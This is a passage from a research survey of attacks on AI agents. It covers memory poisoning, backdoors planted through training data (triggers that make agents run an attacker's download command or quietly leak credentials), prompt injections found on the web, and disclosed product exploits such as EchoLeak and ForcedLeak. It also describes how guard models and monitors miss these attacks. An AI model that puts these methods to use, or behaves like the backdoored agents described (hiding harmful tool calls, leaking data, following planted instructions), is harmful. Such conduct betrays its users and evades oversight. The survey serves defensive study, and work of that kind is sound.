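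The two results do not conflict, because the 25 attacks were chosen from those that had already succeeded. Such a sample can help rule out the possibility that the attacks worked only because the harness lacked a safeguard in the real product, but it cannot give a success rate for the product. If the product resisted exactly the same attacks as the harness, the success rate for unselected agent notes would still be around 6%. If the product were much weaker, a sample of earlier successes would not reveal it. A comparison would also need the attacks that had failed. The manual test ended once the assistant had stored the memory, so it did not measure whether the products would retrieve or use it.

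### When one model writes for another

In some memory systems, a second model, the memory manager, reads the conversation afterward and writes the notes. In the version Pulipaka and colleagues built, the manager saw the user's question and the assistant's reply but never the document. The attack could therefore succeed only if the assistant repeated the false claim in its reply and the manager then stored it.

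This extra step usually lowered the writing rate. For agent notes, it fell from 97.0% to 61.5% with GPT-5.4 and from 91.5% to 46.5% with GPT-5.5. Given identical conversations, Claude Haiku 4.5 as manager stored the attacker's claim in 24% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 64%. Pulipaka and colleagues conclude that the manager matters more than the assistant, but when Sonnet 4.6 is included, the rates in their table vary more between assistants than between managers. Averaged over the five managers, the rate ran from 11% with Sonnet as the assistant to 57% with DeepSeek.

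The canary study by Wang tracks the same kind of handover between two full agents. It comprises 950 runs on five models, including 256 clean controls and 186 runs that used PDF files instead of plain text. Nearly every attacked run exposed the agent to the hostile text, because the task required the agent to call the tool that returned it. The exception was GPT-5-mini, which never opened the PDFs. The high exposure rate therefore results from the study's design and doesn't measure how often agents meet such text.

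In the relay runs, the second agent worked from the first agent's summary of a web page, and both used the same model. The canary string reached the shared memory and appeared in an outgoing call in all eight runs with GPT-4o-mini and all eight with DeepSeek Chat v3. It reached the shared memory in three of 20 runs with GPT-5-mini and in none of 40 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the Claude runs, the second agent received a usable summary without the hostile text.

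Other runs put the text directly into stored memory or into a tool result. The table counts successful attacks.

| Model | Text planted in memory | Text in a tool result | Relay through a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12 of 12 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| DeepSeek Chat v3 | 0 of 24 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 3 of 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
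| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

DeepSeek resisted every attack through planted memory but none through tool results, so testing only one of these channels would have misled a developer about its safety. Its overall rate of 25% includes a fourth type of attack that almost never worked on any model, and it depends on how many runs each type got. With equal numbers of runs, the rate would have been about 51%.

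Wang suggests that DeepSeek trusts stored memories less than live tool results. That can't be the whole explanation, because the second DeepSeek agent in the relay also read the hostile text from memory, and the attack worked all eight times. The wording may have mattered, since another agent's summary reads differently from text the experimenter placed in memory unchanged.

Wang attributes the lack of successful attacks on Claude models in 164 text runs to what happens when the model writes a summary, but most of those runs didn't involve writing one. The direct evidence comes from the 40 relay runs and nine runs with PDFs, in all of which the canary reached the first agent but not the shared memory. Wang's confidence interval for the 40 relay runs allows a true success rate of up to 8%. The model settings also left little randomness, so repeating a case adds less information than testing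 a new one.

### A safe writer may be an unsafe reader

The study tested pairs of different models. No canary got through when Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summary for GPT-4o-mini, but when GPT-4o-mini wrote the summary for Haiku, the canary appeared in Haiku's outgoing report in two of three runs. Wang infers that Haiku filters hostile text when it writes but not when it reads, and recommends having a model like Claude do the writing.

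The 67% rate comes from only three runs, and its interval runs from 21% to 94%. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the table above, where Haiku read text planted in memory 20 times and never acted on it. Perhaps GPT-4o-mini's summary made the text look like a colleague's honest work. Or Haiku may have sent the right person a faithful report that quoted the canary, which the measure would also count as a success. Wang checked 22 successful text runs by hand for refusals that quoted the canary, but this check did not cover the pairs of different models, which used PDFs.

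The canary may also survive when the attacker's instruction does not. In PDF runs where GPT-4o-mini filled both roles and the hostile text was visible on the page, the string reached the second agent every time but never appeared in its report. When DeepSeek wrote the summary instead, GPT-4o-mini reproduced the string in all three runs. Wang guesses that DeepSeek copied the instruction word for word, while GPT-4o-mini paraphrased it until it no longer read like an order. A paraphrase could also keep the instruction but lose the string. MemoryDojo addresses this by having a model judge whether a stored note preserves the attacker's text exactly, in altered form or only in part.

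GPT-4o-mini typically made the harmful call immediately after reading the text. DeepSeek sometimes finished the user's task first, taking up to 12 steps between reading the text and making the harmful call, so a monitor that checks only the next few actions would miss some attacks.

All of these runs used undisguised instructions and one type of task, summarizing material and emailing a report. The results are good evidence that the channel and the position in a chain can change what a model does, but they don't show how the same models would handle subtler text or a longer task.

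### Tests of complete memory systems

Three other studies in 2026 followed attacks through whole agent products instead of single models. The most detailed, *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), ran 310 cases on each of the 24 combinations of two agents (OpenClaw and Hermes), four memory systems and three models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, MiniMax-M3 and GPT-5.5).

In one example, a document for a new supplier gives a payment procedure valid until June 30. The agent stores the payment details but drops the expiry date. In July it applies the expired procedure to an invoice and sends the money to the wrong account. The harm depends on how the system shortened the text as well as on what the attacker wrote.

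MemSecBench counts an attack as complete only if there is evidence from outside the conversation, such as a record in the simulated service that received the data. The figures are averages over the 24 configurations.

| Step | Share of all cases | Share of cases that passed the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Agent writes to memory | 91.1% | 91% |
| The malicious meaning is in memory | 84.2% | 92% |
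| Agent recalls it in a later task | 76.1% | 90% |
| It influences the agent's decision | 53.7% | 71% |
| The harmful outcome follows | 50.3% | 94% |

Few attacks failed at recall or execution. More failed when the agent decided whether to rely on what it had recalled than at any other step. The design helped attacks through the early steps because some cases delivered the malicious content as a direct message from a user, which an agent has good reason to store, and the later tasks gave the agent a natural reason to recall it. Chen and colleagues tested no Claude model, and they ran each case once per configuration.

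No memory system was safer in every setup. Replacing OpenClaw's own memory with Mem0, a popular add-on, lowered the attack success rate with all three models, but the same change in Hermes with MiniMax-M3 raised it from 34.8% to 48.7%.

The study also tested recovery. After a successful poisoning, the agent received a neutral request to clean up its memory. It removed or neutralized the malicious content in 86.3% of cases but kept all the legitimate memories in only 62.5%. It did both in 56.1%. A user who discovers the attack may therefore lose useful notes along with the false one.

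*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared the same two agents on 3,240 attacks. Both ran the open model GPT-OSS-120B, so the differences between them come from the surrounding software. Hermes stored the malicious instruction in 66.7% of cases, and a stored instruction influenced a related later task in 64.7%. OpenClaw's rates were 34.3% and 17.4%. Dash and colleagues call the storage rate the attack success rate, though nothing harmful has happened at that point. Multiplying the storage and influence rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives combined rates of about 43% for Hermes and 5% for OpenClaw.

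They explain the second difference by how each agent loads its memory. Hermes puts stored memory into the prompt at the start of every session, so a stored note enters the context again automatically. OpenClaw has to call a search tool before it sees a memory. The 17.4% therefore doesn't distinguish between two kinds of failed attack, since the agent may have read the note and disregarded it or may never have searched. If the agent never searched in most of the failed attacks, the model would be no more resistant in OpenClaw than in Hermes, and loading memory automatically would leave it exposed to the attack.

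### A live agent that trusts its owner

In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) attacked an OpenClaw agent connected to real Gmail and Stripe accounts, with Stripe in test mode. They measured whether the agent accepted a false entry and, in separate runs with the entry already in place, whether it took the harmful action. An attack succeeded only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation, so a clarifying question counted as a defense.

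In one scenario, the attacker gets the agent to record that its owner routinely refunds customers in batches. When the agent later receives a vague request for the usual refunds, it issues them without checking, whereas it asks first if it doesn't have the false record.

| Model | False memory accepted | Harmful action, with the memory in place |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 100% |
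| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75% | 80% |

These rates are higher than most of the others, for two reasons that limit what they show about attacks by outsiders. First, the false entries reached the agent as messages in its normal chat channel, not in a web page or document it read, so the first column measures how readily an agent accepts a statement from someone who appears to be its owner. Second, the later requests asked for something close to the harmful action. Even without any poisoning, the agents carried out between 10% (Opus 4.6) and 37% (Gemini) of the harmful actions. Wang and colleagues deserve credit for measuring this baseline, which few studies of memory report.

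Wang and colleagues' figure of 80% or more for stored memories is hard to reconcile with the 17.4% that Dash and colleagues found for the same product. The two studies used different models and describe the software differently. Wang and colleagues say that OpenClaw loads its memory file at the start of each session, whereas Dash and colleagues describe a search that the agent must choose to run. The two groups may have tested different versions or different kinds of memory. If both descriptions are accurate for the setups tested, automatic loading would explain part of the difference, as it does for Hermes.

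The same study shows an attack that bypasses the model's judgment. A skill in OpenClaw can include both written instructions, which the model reads, and a program, which the computer runs. Opus 4.6 acted on hostile written instructions in only 3.3% of runs, but hostile programs worked in 100% because the agent ran them without reading them. GPT-5.4 acted on hostile written instructions in 35.0% of runs. Hostile programs worked less often against it than against Opus, in 77.1% of runs, because it sometimes read the program and declined to run it. Averaged over both forms, the two models' rates were similar, at 55.4% and 57.7%, despite these differences.

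### Where the attacks fail

All of these studies give the agent the hostile text, or a task that leads straight to it, so they can't show how many attacks would fail before that point. Beyond it, they all find that retrieval stops few attacks if the later task is related to the stored note and the system searches or loads its memory automatically. It is reasonable to rely on false memories not being retrieved only if the later task is unrelated to them, and some embedding searches can retrieve them even then.

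Most attacks that fail do so either when the model decides whether to write the note or when it decides whether to act on it, and which step stops them depends on the model. When Claude models read hostile text in a document or web page, they mostly stopped the attack at the writing step, both in Wang's relay and in the agent notes studied by Pulipaka and colleagues. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote most of what attackers wanted, and attacks on them failed most often at the point of use, as in MemSecBench. Attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro failed more often at the writing step, and attacks on Kimi K2.6 failed about equally at both.

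Even a single model's resistance at the writing step can vary between attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept the hostile text out of memory in all 20 of its relay runs but accepted every false memory that came through the OpenClaw owner's chat. The contents differed, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that the model rejects orders from an untrusted page and has much less defense against a plausible statement from someone it has reason to obey.

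*The Price of Safety* (2026) sorts memory defenses into three groups: checks when the agent writes a record, when it retrieves one, and just before it acts. *MemPoison* (2026) describes poisoned records that a check at writing alone can miss, even if the model judges each one sensibly as it arrives. These records look harmless individually and lead the agent to do what the attacker wants only when it retrieves several together, or when an ordinary later event activates one of them.

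## Experiments that poison training data

An agent can also misbehave because of something its model learned in training. The attacker gets in when their examples enter the training set, pass the developer's filters and have an effect that survives later training. They change the decision when the learned behavior appears while people are using the agent. A model that always misbehaved would fail its first tests, so attackers usually plant a *backdoor*, a behavior that appears only when a particular *trigger*, such as a phrase or a date, is in the context.

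Different people can poison each stage of training. Pretraining uses vast amounts of text, mostly from the public web, where almost anyone can publish. Fine-tuning uses a much smaller set of chosen examples, so an attacker usually has to supply some of them or release a poisoned model for others to build on. Developers often train agents on *trajectories*, step-by-step records of what an agent saw and did. Some developers have a stronger agent, the teacher, produce these records by using websites and tools. Someone who controls one of those websites can influence the records without access to the training set.

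### How an outsider gets in

Early research on poisoning mostly assumed that the attacker could alter the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined whether this was realistic in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Image datasets such as LAION-400M were lists of web addresses from which each user downloaded the pictures. Some domains on the lists had expired, and anyone who bought one could serve different pictures from it. An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M for $60. Developers also train on copies of Wikipedia, which were made on a predictable schedule, so a vandal could edit an article just before it was copied and leave moderators too little time to undo the change. Six of the ten datasets in the study have since adopted checks that detect altered files.

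Pretraining text for language models comes from crawls of the whole web, and developers discard most of it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would survive this process. They found comment sections on 3.4% of about 182,000 crawled pages. When they replaced the comments in stored copies with their own text, 71.9% of the insertions survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters used for an open model's training data:

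P(included) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

At this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the final dataset, or about 6,300 if they skipped pages that have no comment section. The true number could be higher, because Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live sites, where moderators or spam filters might have removed the comments. They also sampled pages that a crawler had already visited, whereas an attacker can't be sure which pages the next crawl will include.

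Some poison has reached training data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced the output of tools that opponents of AI use to feed generated pages to crawlers. In the first half of 2026, Common Crawl, the public archive behind many training sets, stored 564 distinct documents from three sites that served such pages. Only 14 came from Poison Fountain, a service that deliberately produces faulty text and code. The others came from endless mazes of pages that waste a crawler's time. One maze page from an earlier crawl reached FineWeb, a released pretraining dataset.

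All three sites belonged to the tools' own developers, and Common Crawl had no record of the one independent Poison Fountain site in the study. Filters would have removed little of the faulty code that did get in. A public filtering pipeline kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub, although reviewers found errors in 66.5% of the code samples they checked. For text, the share kept ranged from 0.1% to 50.8% depending on the pipeline. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on this material, so their results cover only whether it can get into training data.

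### The 250-document result

Experiments that measure the effect of poisoned data usually start with the poison already in the training set. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) reported that when 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned, the effects lasted through later training for every attack goal tested except jailbreaking. For a large model, 0.1% of the pretraining data is a lot of text, which suggested that larger models would be harder to poison.

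In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported evidence against this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They fixed the number of poisoned documents instead of the percentage. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Each model's data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They also varied the amount of clean data for the two smaller sizes and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

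The poisoned documents paired a trigger phrase with random gibberish, a backdoor meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. The researchers measured success by how improbable each token of the output became. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's.

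The same pattern appeared in a smaller set of fine-tuning experiments on a more harmful behavior, complying with dangerous requests when a trigger was present. For Llama 3.1 8B, the attack's success depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

The result is strong evidence that larger training sets do not dilute this kind of backdoor. The experiment did not test how an outsider would get 250 documents into the training set, because the researchers inserted them. Anthropic acknowledged that attackers' main obstacle was already getting material into the training set, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

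The study also does not show whether so few documents could make an agent do harm. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish as the backdoor's output partly because they could measure it right after pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model misuse tools has to survive the later training that teaches the model to use them, and the researchers did not test realistic post-training. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

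### From gibberish to commands

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained three small models on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, with poison making up 0.1% of the data. They then turned each model into a command-line agent with clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server.

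The researchers tested two triggers. One was a rare string of characters in material attached to an unrelated task. An attacker would have to plant this string where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the name of a particular company. Such a path can appear in an employee's ordinary request, so the attacker has nothing left to do once the company starts using the agent.

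| Model size | Ordinary file path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These are the shares of prompts for which the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts. They are not comparable with the single-attempt rates in most other studies, since 92.7% over 32 attempts could come from an average of about 8% per attempt. They also count commands the agent wrote, so they measure changed decisions, not the effects of the commands.

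In the control tests, unpoisoned models never issued the command, and poisoned models issued it in at most 0.06% of samples when the trigger was absent. The largest poisoned models produced the correct first word of a shell command in 67.2% of ordinary tests, against 64.6% for an unpoisoned model, so usefulness tests would not have exposed the backdoor.

The form of the poison mattered as much as the trigger. The 92.7% came from documents that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact, while fake transcripts of an agent obeying the trigger produced 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training overwrites a pattern of response more easily than a belief, but they did not test this directly.

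These results should not be combined with the 250-document figure, because poisoning 0.1% of the data took about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents, ten times the number in the earlier study, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts within 32 attempts, in a single training run. Hu and colleagues did not test the file-path trigger with fewer documents, and it might need far less poison than the rare string. But if half a million documents had to enter through web comments at the rate Graf and colleagues estimated, the attacker would have to try to comment on several hundred million pages.

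The evidence on model size also conflicts. Graf and colleagues trained models on poison that favored one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When poison made up 0.1% of the training data, it shifted the preferences of their largest pretrained model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, by 19 percentage points. Clean fine-tuning reduced that shift to 2.6 points but left a shift of 7.4 points in a model one-twentieth the size. Larger models therefore retained less of the poison than smaller ones, whereas they retained more in Hu and colleagues' experiments, possibly because ordinary fine-tuning conversations can alter a general preference but seldom contain the trigger for a backdoor. Neither study included models close in size to the leading commercial ones.

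### Poisoned fine-tuning data and agent records

Attackers who can reach the fine-tuning data need far fewer examples. BadAgent, an early demonstration from 2024, produced the attacker's action in over 85% of triggered tests. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that BadAgent used at most 500 malicious examples, but that these made up half of the fine-tuning data in the main experiments.

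In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested how few poisoned training records an attack needs. They fine-tuned models on records of agents serving retail customers or browsing websites. Each poisoned record paired an innocuous-looking trigger with a call that sent the user's data to an outside server. Among 4,000 retail records, 40 poisoned ones had no effect, 80 caused the leak in 1% of triggered tasks, and 100 caused it in 97%. Among 45,000 web records, 225 was the smallest number of poisoned ones that had any effect, and 454 caused the leak in 99% of triggered tasks. The poisoned agents completed about as many of their users' tasks as agents trained on clean records.

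The attack's success depended heavily on the trigger's wording. With 5% of the web records poisoned, a natural-sounding trigger worked in 98.2% of tasks, while a random-looking string of the same length worked in 8.4%.

In these experiments the researchers placed the poisoned records in the training set. In a further experiment, they tested part of the entry stage by planting a prompt injection in a tool or web page that the teacher agent used while collecting records. A poisoned record entered the training data only if the teacher followed the injection. In the web version, the record also had to get past one model that gave it a goal and another that judged its quality. Poisoned records made up 5% of the retail data and 2.3% of the web data.

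After training on the poisoned records, the student agent followed the same injection in 100% of retail tasks, up from 17%, and in 91.7% of web tasks, up from 41%. This is useful evidence that one successful injection during data collection can make a later agent more vulnerable, although a student trained on clean records would have been a better comparison than the same student before training. The experiment doesn't show how often a teacher would come across an attacker's page, because the researchers put the injection in pages and tools the teacher was already using.

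### What later training removes

Clean training does not reliably remove a backdoor from an agent. Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned heavily poisoned models on thousands of clean examples, and the trigger still worked in more than 90% of airline customer-service tasks and in every web task. In another test, three rounds of reinforcement learning raised the share of retail tasks the agent completed from 35.4% to 45.3% but left the rate of triggered leaks at almost 100%. The trigger never appeared during this training, and the agent was rewarded only for finishing the task, so the training did not discourage the leak.

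A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't train against it directly. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tried an indirect method on Qwen3-8B, an open model, in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. They first gave the model backdoors that worked almost every time with the trigger and never without it. Then, acting as the defender, they installed a second backdoor with a known trigger and trained the model to ignore that trigger.

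Installing the second backdoor erased the original in about 56% of 115 experiments. In some of the others, the original trigger set off the defender's chosen action instead. The second step removed almost all the backdoors that remained. The method was less reliable when the model already had several backdoors, since installing another erased only about 36% of them.

Huang and colleagues also found that a model can recognize a trigger without acting on it. When they trained models to acknowledge the known trigger and decline the malicious action, the models still recognized the trigger every time.

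### Why the context can look harmless

Many run-time defenses look for hostile instructions in untrusted content, but a backdoored model may need none there because it learned the instruction in training. The triggers in Huang and colleagues' experiments included place names, formal language and requests written in French. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes SilentCall, an agent that behaved correctly until the system date reached a chosen year. It then leaked credentials in at least 99.6% of triggered requests by adding a second tool call to the legitimate one, and its visible reply never mentioned the added call.

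A filter for untrusted content can't remove a trigger that comes from the system clock or the user's own request. Comparing the agent's action with and without the untrusted content wouldn't reveal a difference either, because the trigger is present both times. Blocking every file path that contains a company's name would stop that company's employees from working. A rare string on a web page is easier for a detector to find, but it doesn't have to contain an instruction.

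Defenders can still inspect the harmful action itself. Monitoring tool calls could catch SilentCall, and Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run. But such a check has to recognize the action as harmful. In Boisvert and colleagues' web experiment with the poisoned teacher, the trained agent leaked data in 91.7% of tasks without a guard model. The rate was 84.6% with one guard model and 92.7% with another, although each inspected both what the agent read and what it did.

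## Attacks seen on the open web and in products in use

Researchers built nearly all the attacks described so far. Most evidence about what other people attempt comes from security teams, which scan public web pages for planted instructions and examine suspicious sites and links in their customers' traffic. Researchers also publish attacks that worked on commercial products.

Reports of this kind often fail to distinguish between the number of pages that contain an injection, the number of agents that read one, and the number that obeyed it. The first is by far the easiest to collect, because a scanner can fetch a page but can't detect which agents have visited it or what they did next.

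### How much of the web contains injections

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) carried out the most thorough scan so far in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive, or 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection and found 27,860 matches. Many of these came from tutorials or news articles about prompt injection, so two reviewers kept only text that functioned as an instruction to a machine. That left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000.

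There are far more pages than hosts because an operator can add the same text to every page of a site. Site operators added 80.6% of the injections. More than half of those were in HTTP headers, lines of metadata that a server sends with a page and a browser never displays. Another 17.6% of all injections were in material that others had supplied to a platform, such as job postings. Comments and other user posts, where RedTeamCUA and MUZZLE put their attacks, accounted for only 1.8%.

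To study what the injections were for, Khodayari and colleagues added 3,312 more from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. They found these by searching for injection phrases, so the extra cases don't help estimate how common injections are. One injection can appear in several rows of the table.

| Apparent aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Make the model produce nonsense, or disrupt it in some other way | 8,894 | 1,864 |
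| Restrict the reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Get an AI visitor to reveal itself | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the model's task, with no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source, review or job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Data theft, a standard goal in laboratory tests, accounted for fewer than one injection in a thousand. Much of the rest came from a dispute between website owners and the operators of crawlers that copy their pages. For example, an owner might add an instruction to output random numbers to spoil the crawlers' data, which is a nuisance to an agent's user but does not rob them. The wording was repetitive, with 54 templates covering 95% of the injections.

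The injections tend to stay online. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection at that time. Injections were rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites than on obscure ones, so fewer agents probably come across them.

In April 2026 Google published *AI threats in the wild*, its own scan of several Common Crawl archives. Google searched for common phrases, had its Gemini model judge whether each suspicious passage fit the page's subject, and had people review the results. It mostly found individual site owners running experiments or playing pranks. It found few attempts to steal data and little sign that attackers had taken up the advanced methods researchers published in 2025. The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no absolute figures, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or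 many thousands.

### Trying the injections on models

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models obey the injections they had found. They drew 100 distinct injections at random and asked 13 models to summarize the pages containing them. Each model received every page in four formats: plain text, HTML, the server's complete response including headers, and a snapshot of the page as a browser renders it. The researchers read all 5,200 outputs.

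Models followed the injection in 81 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 3.9% for plain text, 1.1% each for HTML and snapshots, and 0.2% for complete responses. Small open models did worst, following the injection in 8% of plain-text runs. The two closed-source models followed it in five of 800 runs and pointed it out in about a quarter. In six runs across the whole test, a model identified the injection and followed it anyway.

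Khodayari and colleagues argue that HTML protects a model by showing that the injected text was hidden from human readers. That is plausible, but some of the low rates are due to output failures. HTML and complete responses are long, and some models ran out of room and produced no usable output in 20.3% and 25.8% of runs, respectively. Plain text leaves out the headers, so any of the 100 injections that came from a header would not have reached the model. The rates therefore combine injections that never reached the model with injections that reached it and failed.

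They also measure only what the model wrote. A summary in German counted as a success if the page contained an instruction to write in German. The models had no tools, so the test doesn't show whether an agent would have sent an email or made a payment.

### Campaigns aimed at agents

Security companies look specifically for malicious sites, so their reports contain more serious attempts. In March 2026 Palo Alto Networks described twelve cases from its own telemetry. It also analyzed a scam advertisement for military glasses that it had first reported in December 2025. The advertisement's page contained 24 injections, hidden in different ways, with instructions for any AI system reviewing advertisements to approve the ad. The company knows of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling an ad-checking system in use.

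Palo Alto Networks grades an injection's severity by what the attacker wanted. Attempts to destroy data made up 14.2% of the injections in its telemetry, and it classes them all as critical. Google found similar text on the web and thought it unlikely to work. The two assessments are compatible because a critical rating doesn't mean an attack is likely to succeed. The danger also depends on what the agent can do. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, Mayur Sewani of the security company Forcepoint says a browser assistant that can only summarize is low-risk.

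Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from mid-2026, describes two campaigns whose operators worked both to get their text in front of agents and to change what the agents did. One campaign used a site posing as documentation for a Python software package, filled with keywords so that it would rank high when an agent or a person searched for help with the package. Hidden text on the site presented a $3 payment as a routine step in getting a license key. The other campaign used a site imitating DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, with text telling models to recommend the fake site as the official one.

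Zscaler built its own agent, gave it a payment tool with no spending limit, and tried the first site on 26 models in a sandbox. Four paid: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the second test, no model trusted the fake DeBank site when it could also see the real one. GPT-5.4 trusted the fake when it could compare it with other web pages but not the official site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 trusted it when it had nothing to compare it with.

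Zscaler calls these results "measurable real-world impact", which is too strong because they involved no real money. Nothing in the report shows that anyone's agent paid. The scammers' cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but for larger amounts than the site requested, and the site offered human visitors the same ways to pay. One of the sites, which sells running shoes, is also among Palo Alto Networks' twelve cases, so adding the companies' findings together would count some attacks twice.

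Microsoft reported a milder practice in February 2026. Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft found 50 such prompts from 31 companies, all real businesses, in 60 days of links from email traffic. It did not report how many people clicked or count how many assistants stored the instruction, but it gave customers a query for finding clicks in their own records.

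Other publications have reported these attempts as actual harm. The OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its AI incident monitor, puts the number of companies at over 50 and reports that the attacks led to biased recommendations. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), also AI-generated, attributes financial losses to the campaigns that Zscaler had tested only in a sandbox. Anyone who counts incidents from such a database will overestimate how often agents have obeyed.

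| Report | Injections found | Users' agents that read one | Agents or models that obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 9,676 pages among 1.2 billion addresses | No figure | 81 of 5,200 test summaries |
| Google | Malicious injections up 32%, no total | No figure | No figure |
| Palo Alto Networks | Twelve cases and one scam advertisement described, no total | No figure | No figure |
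| Zscaler | Two campaigns on 11 sites | No figure | 4 of 26 models paid in a sandbox |
| Microsoft | 50 prompts from 31 companies | No figure | No figure |

### Attacks that researchers disclosed

Published attacks on products show the whole path from entry to effect, which scans can't. Brodt and colleagues coded 36 incidents and studies, dated from February 2023 to January 2026, by which of the seven stages of their kill chain each one covered. None covered more than five stages. Their table lists 22 that covered at least four, though their abstract gives that count as "at least twenty-one".

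They conclude that attacks have grown steadily more complex. No case from 2023 covered four stages, compared with seven of 12 from 2024 and 15 of 21 from 2025 and January 2026. This is thin evidence of a trend, since there were only three cases in 2023 and the rise after 2024 is small enough to be chance. The criteria for counting a stage are also fairly loose. An email that waits in a mailbox until the assistant retrieves it counts as persistence, so an attack can gain a stage just because the product searches mail. Products also gained more tools and memory over the same period, which let researchers demonstrate attacks with more stages.

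The number of stages in an attack is also a poor guide to its severity. In January 2026, days after Anthropic launched its agent Claude Cowork, the security company PromptArmor showed that a hostile skill file could be used to steal files through it. The attack covered only three stages, but stolen files are a worse outcome than many of the longer chains produced.

EchoLeak, which Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for workplace email and documents. The attacker sent the text by email, as any outsider could, and it stayed in the mailbox until Copilot retrieved it. Brodt and colleagues list Copilot's automatic mixing of retrieved material in place of the jailbreak used in other cases. That mixing apparently put the attacker's text and the company's private data in the same context. The data then left without the user clicking on anything, so a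 more careful employee would not have prevented the theft.

A few months later, Noma Security disclosed ForcedLeak, an attack that placed an instruction in a public web form where potential customers leave their details for a sales team. Salesforce's Agentforce retrieved the entry as an ordinary sales lead, followed the instruction and sent out customer records. A list of approved web domains should have blocked the transfer, but one domain on the list had expired, and anyone could buy it for $5.

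Each stage of this attack has a different possible fix. Removing the expired domain from the list would stop the effect, but the agent would still obey the next hostile form. Screening the forms would reduce reach but might lose genuine customers. Training the model to ignore instructions in sales leads would address the decision. Brodt and colleagues coded the attacks but not the vendors' responses, so their table doesn't show which of the three stages vendors usually fix.

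Reprompt, which Varonis Threat Labs demonstrated on Microsoft Copilot in January 2026, began with a single click on a link. The link contained a prompt, which Copilot treated as the user's own message. Copilot then repeatedly fetched new instructions from the attacker's server, so the attacker could change the request during the session. Only one other of the 36 cases, a 2024 attack on ChatGPT's memory, controlled the assistant remotely through prompts alone.

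The companies behind the "Summarize with AI" buttons also used links with prompts inside them. Microsoft lists protections against these and similar attacks at several stages. It filters known injection patterns so that fewer attacks reach the context. It separates the user's instructions from outside content, which is meant to protect the decision. It also lets users inspect and delete what the assistant has remembered, so they can keep a planted note out of later conversations. Separating instructions from outside content seems badly suited to links, because the link puts the attacker's text in the box where the user types. Microsoft reports that it could no longer reproduce some of the behaviors described earlier, but it doesn't specify which protection was responsible.

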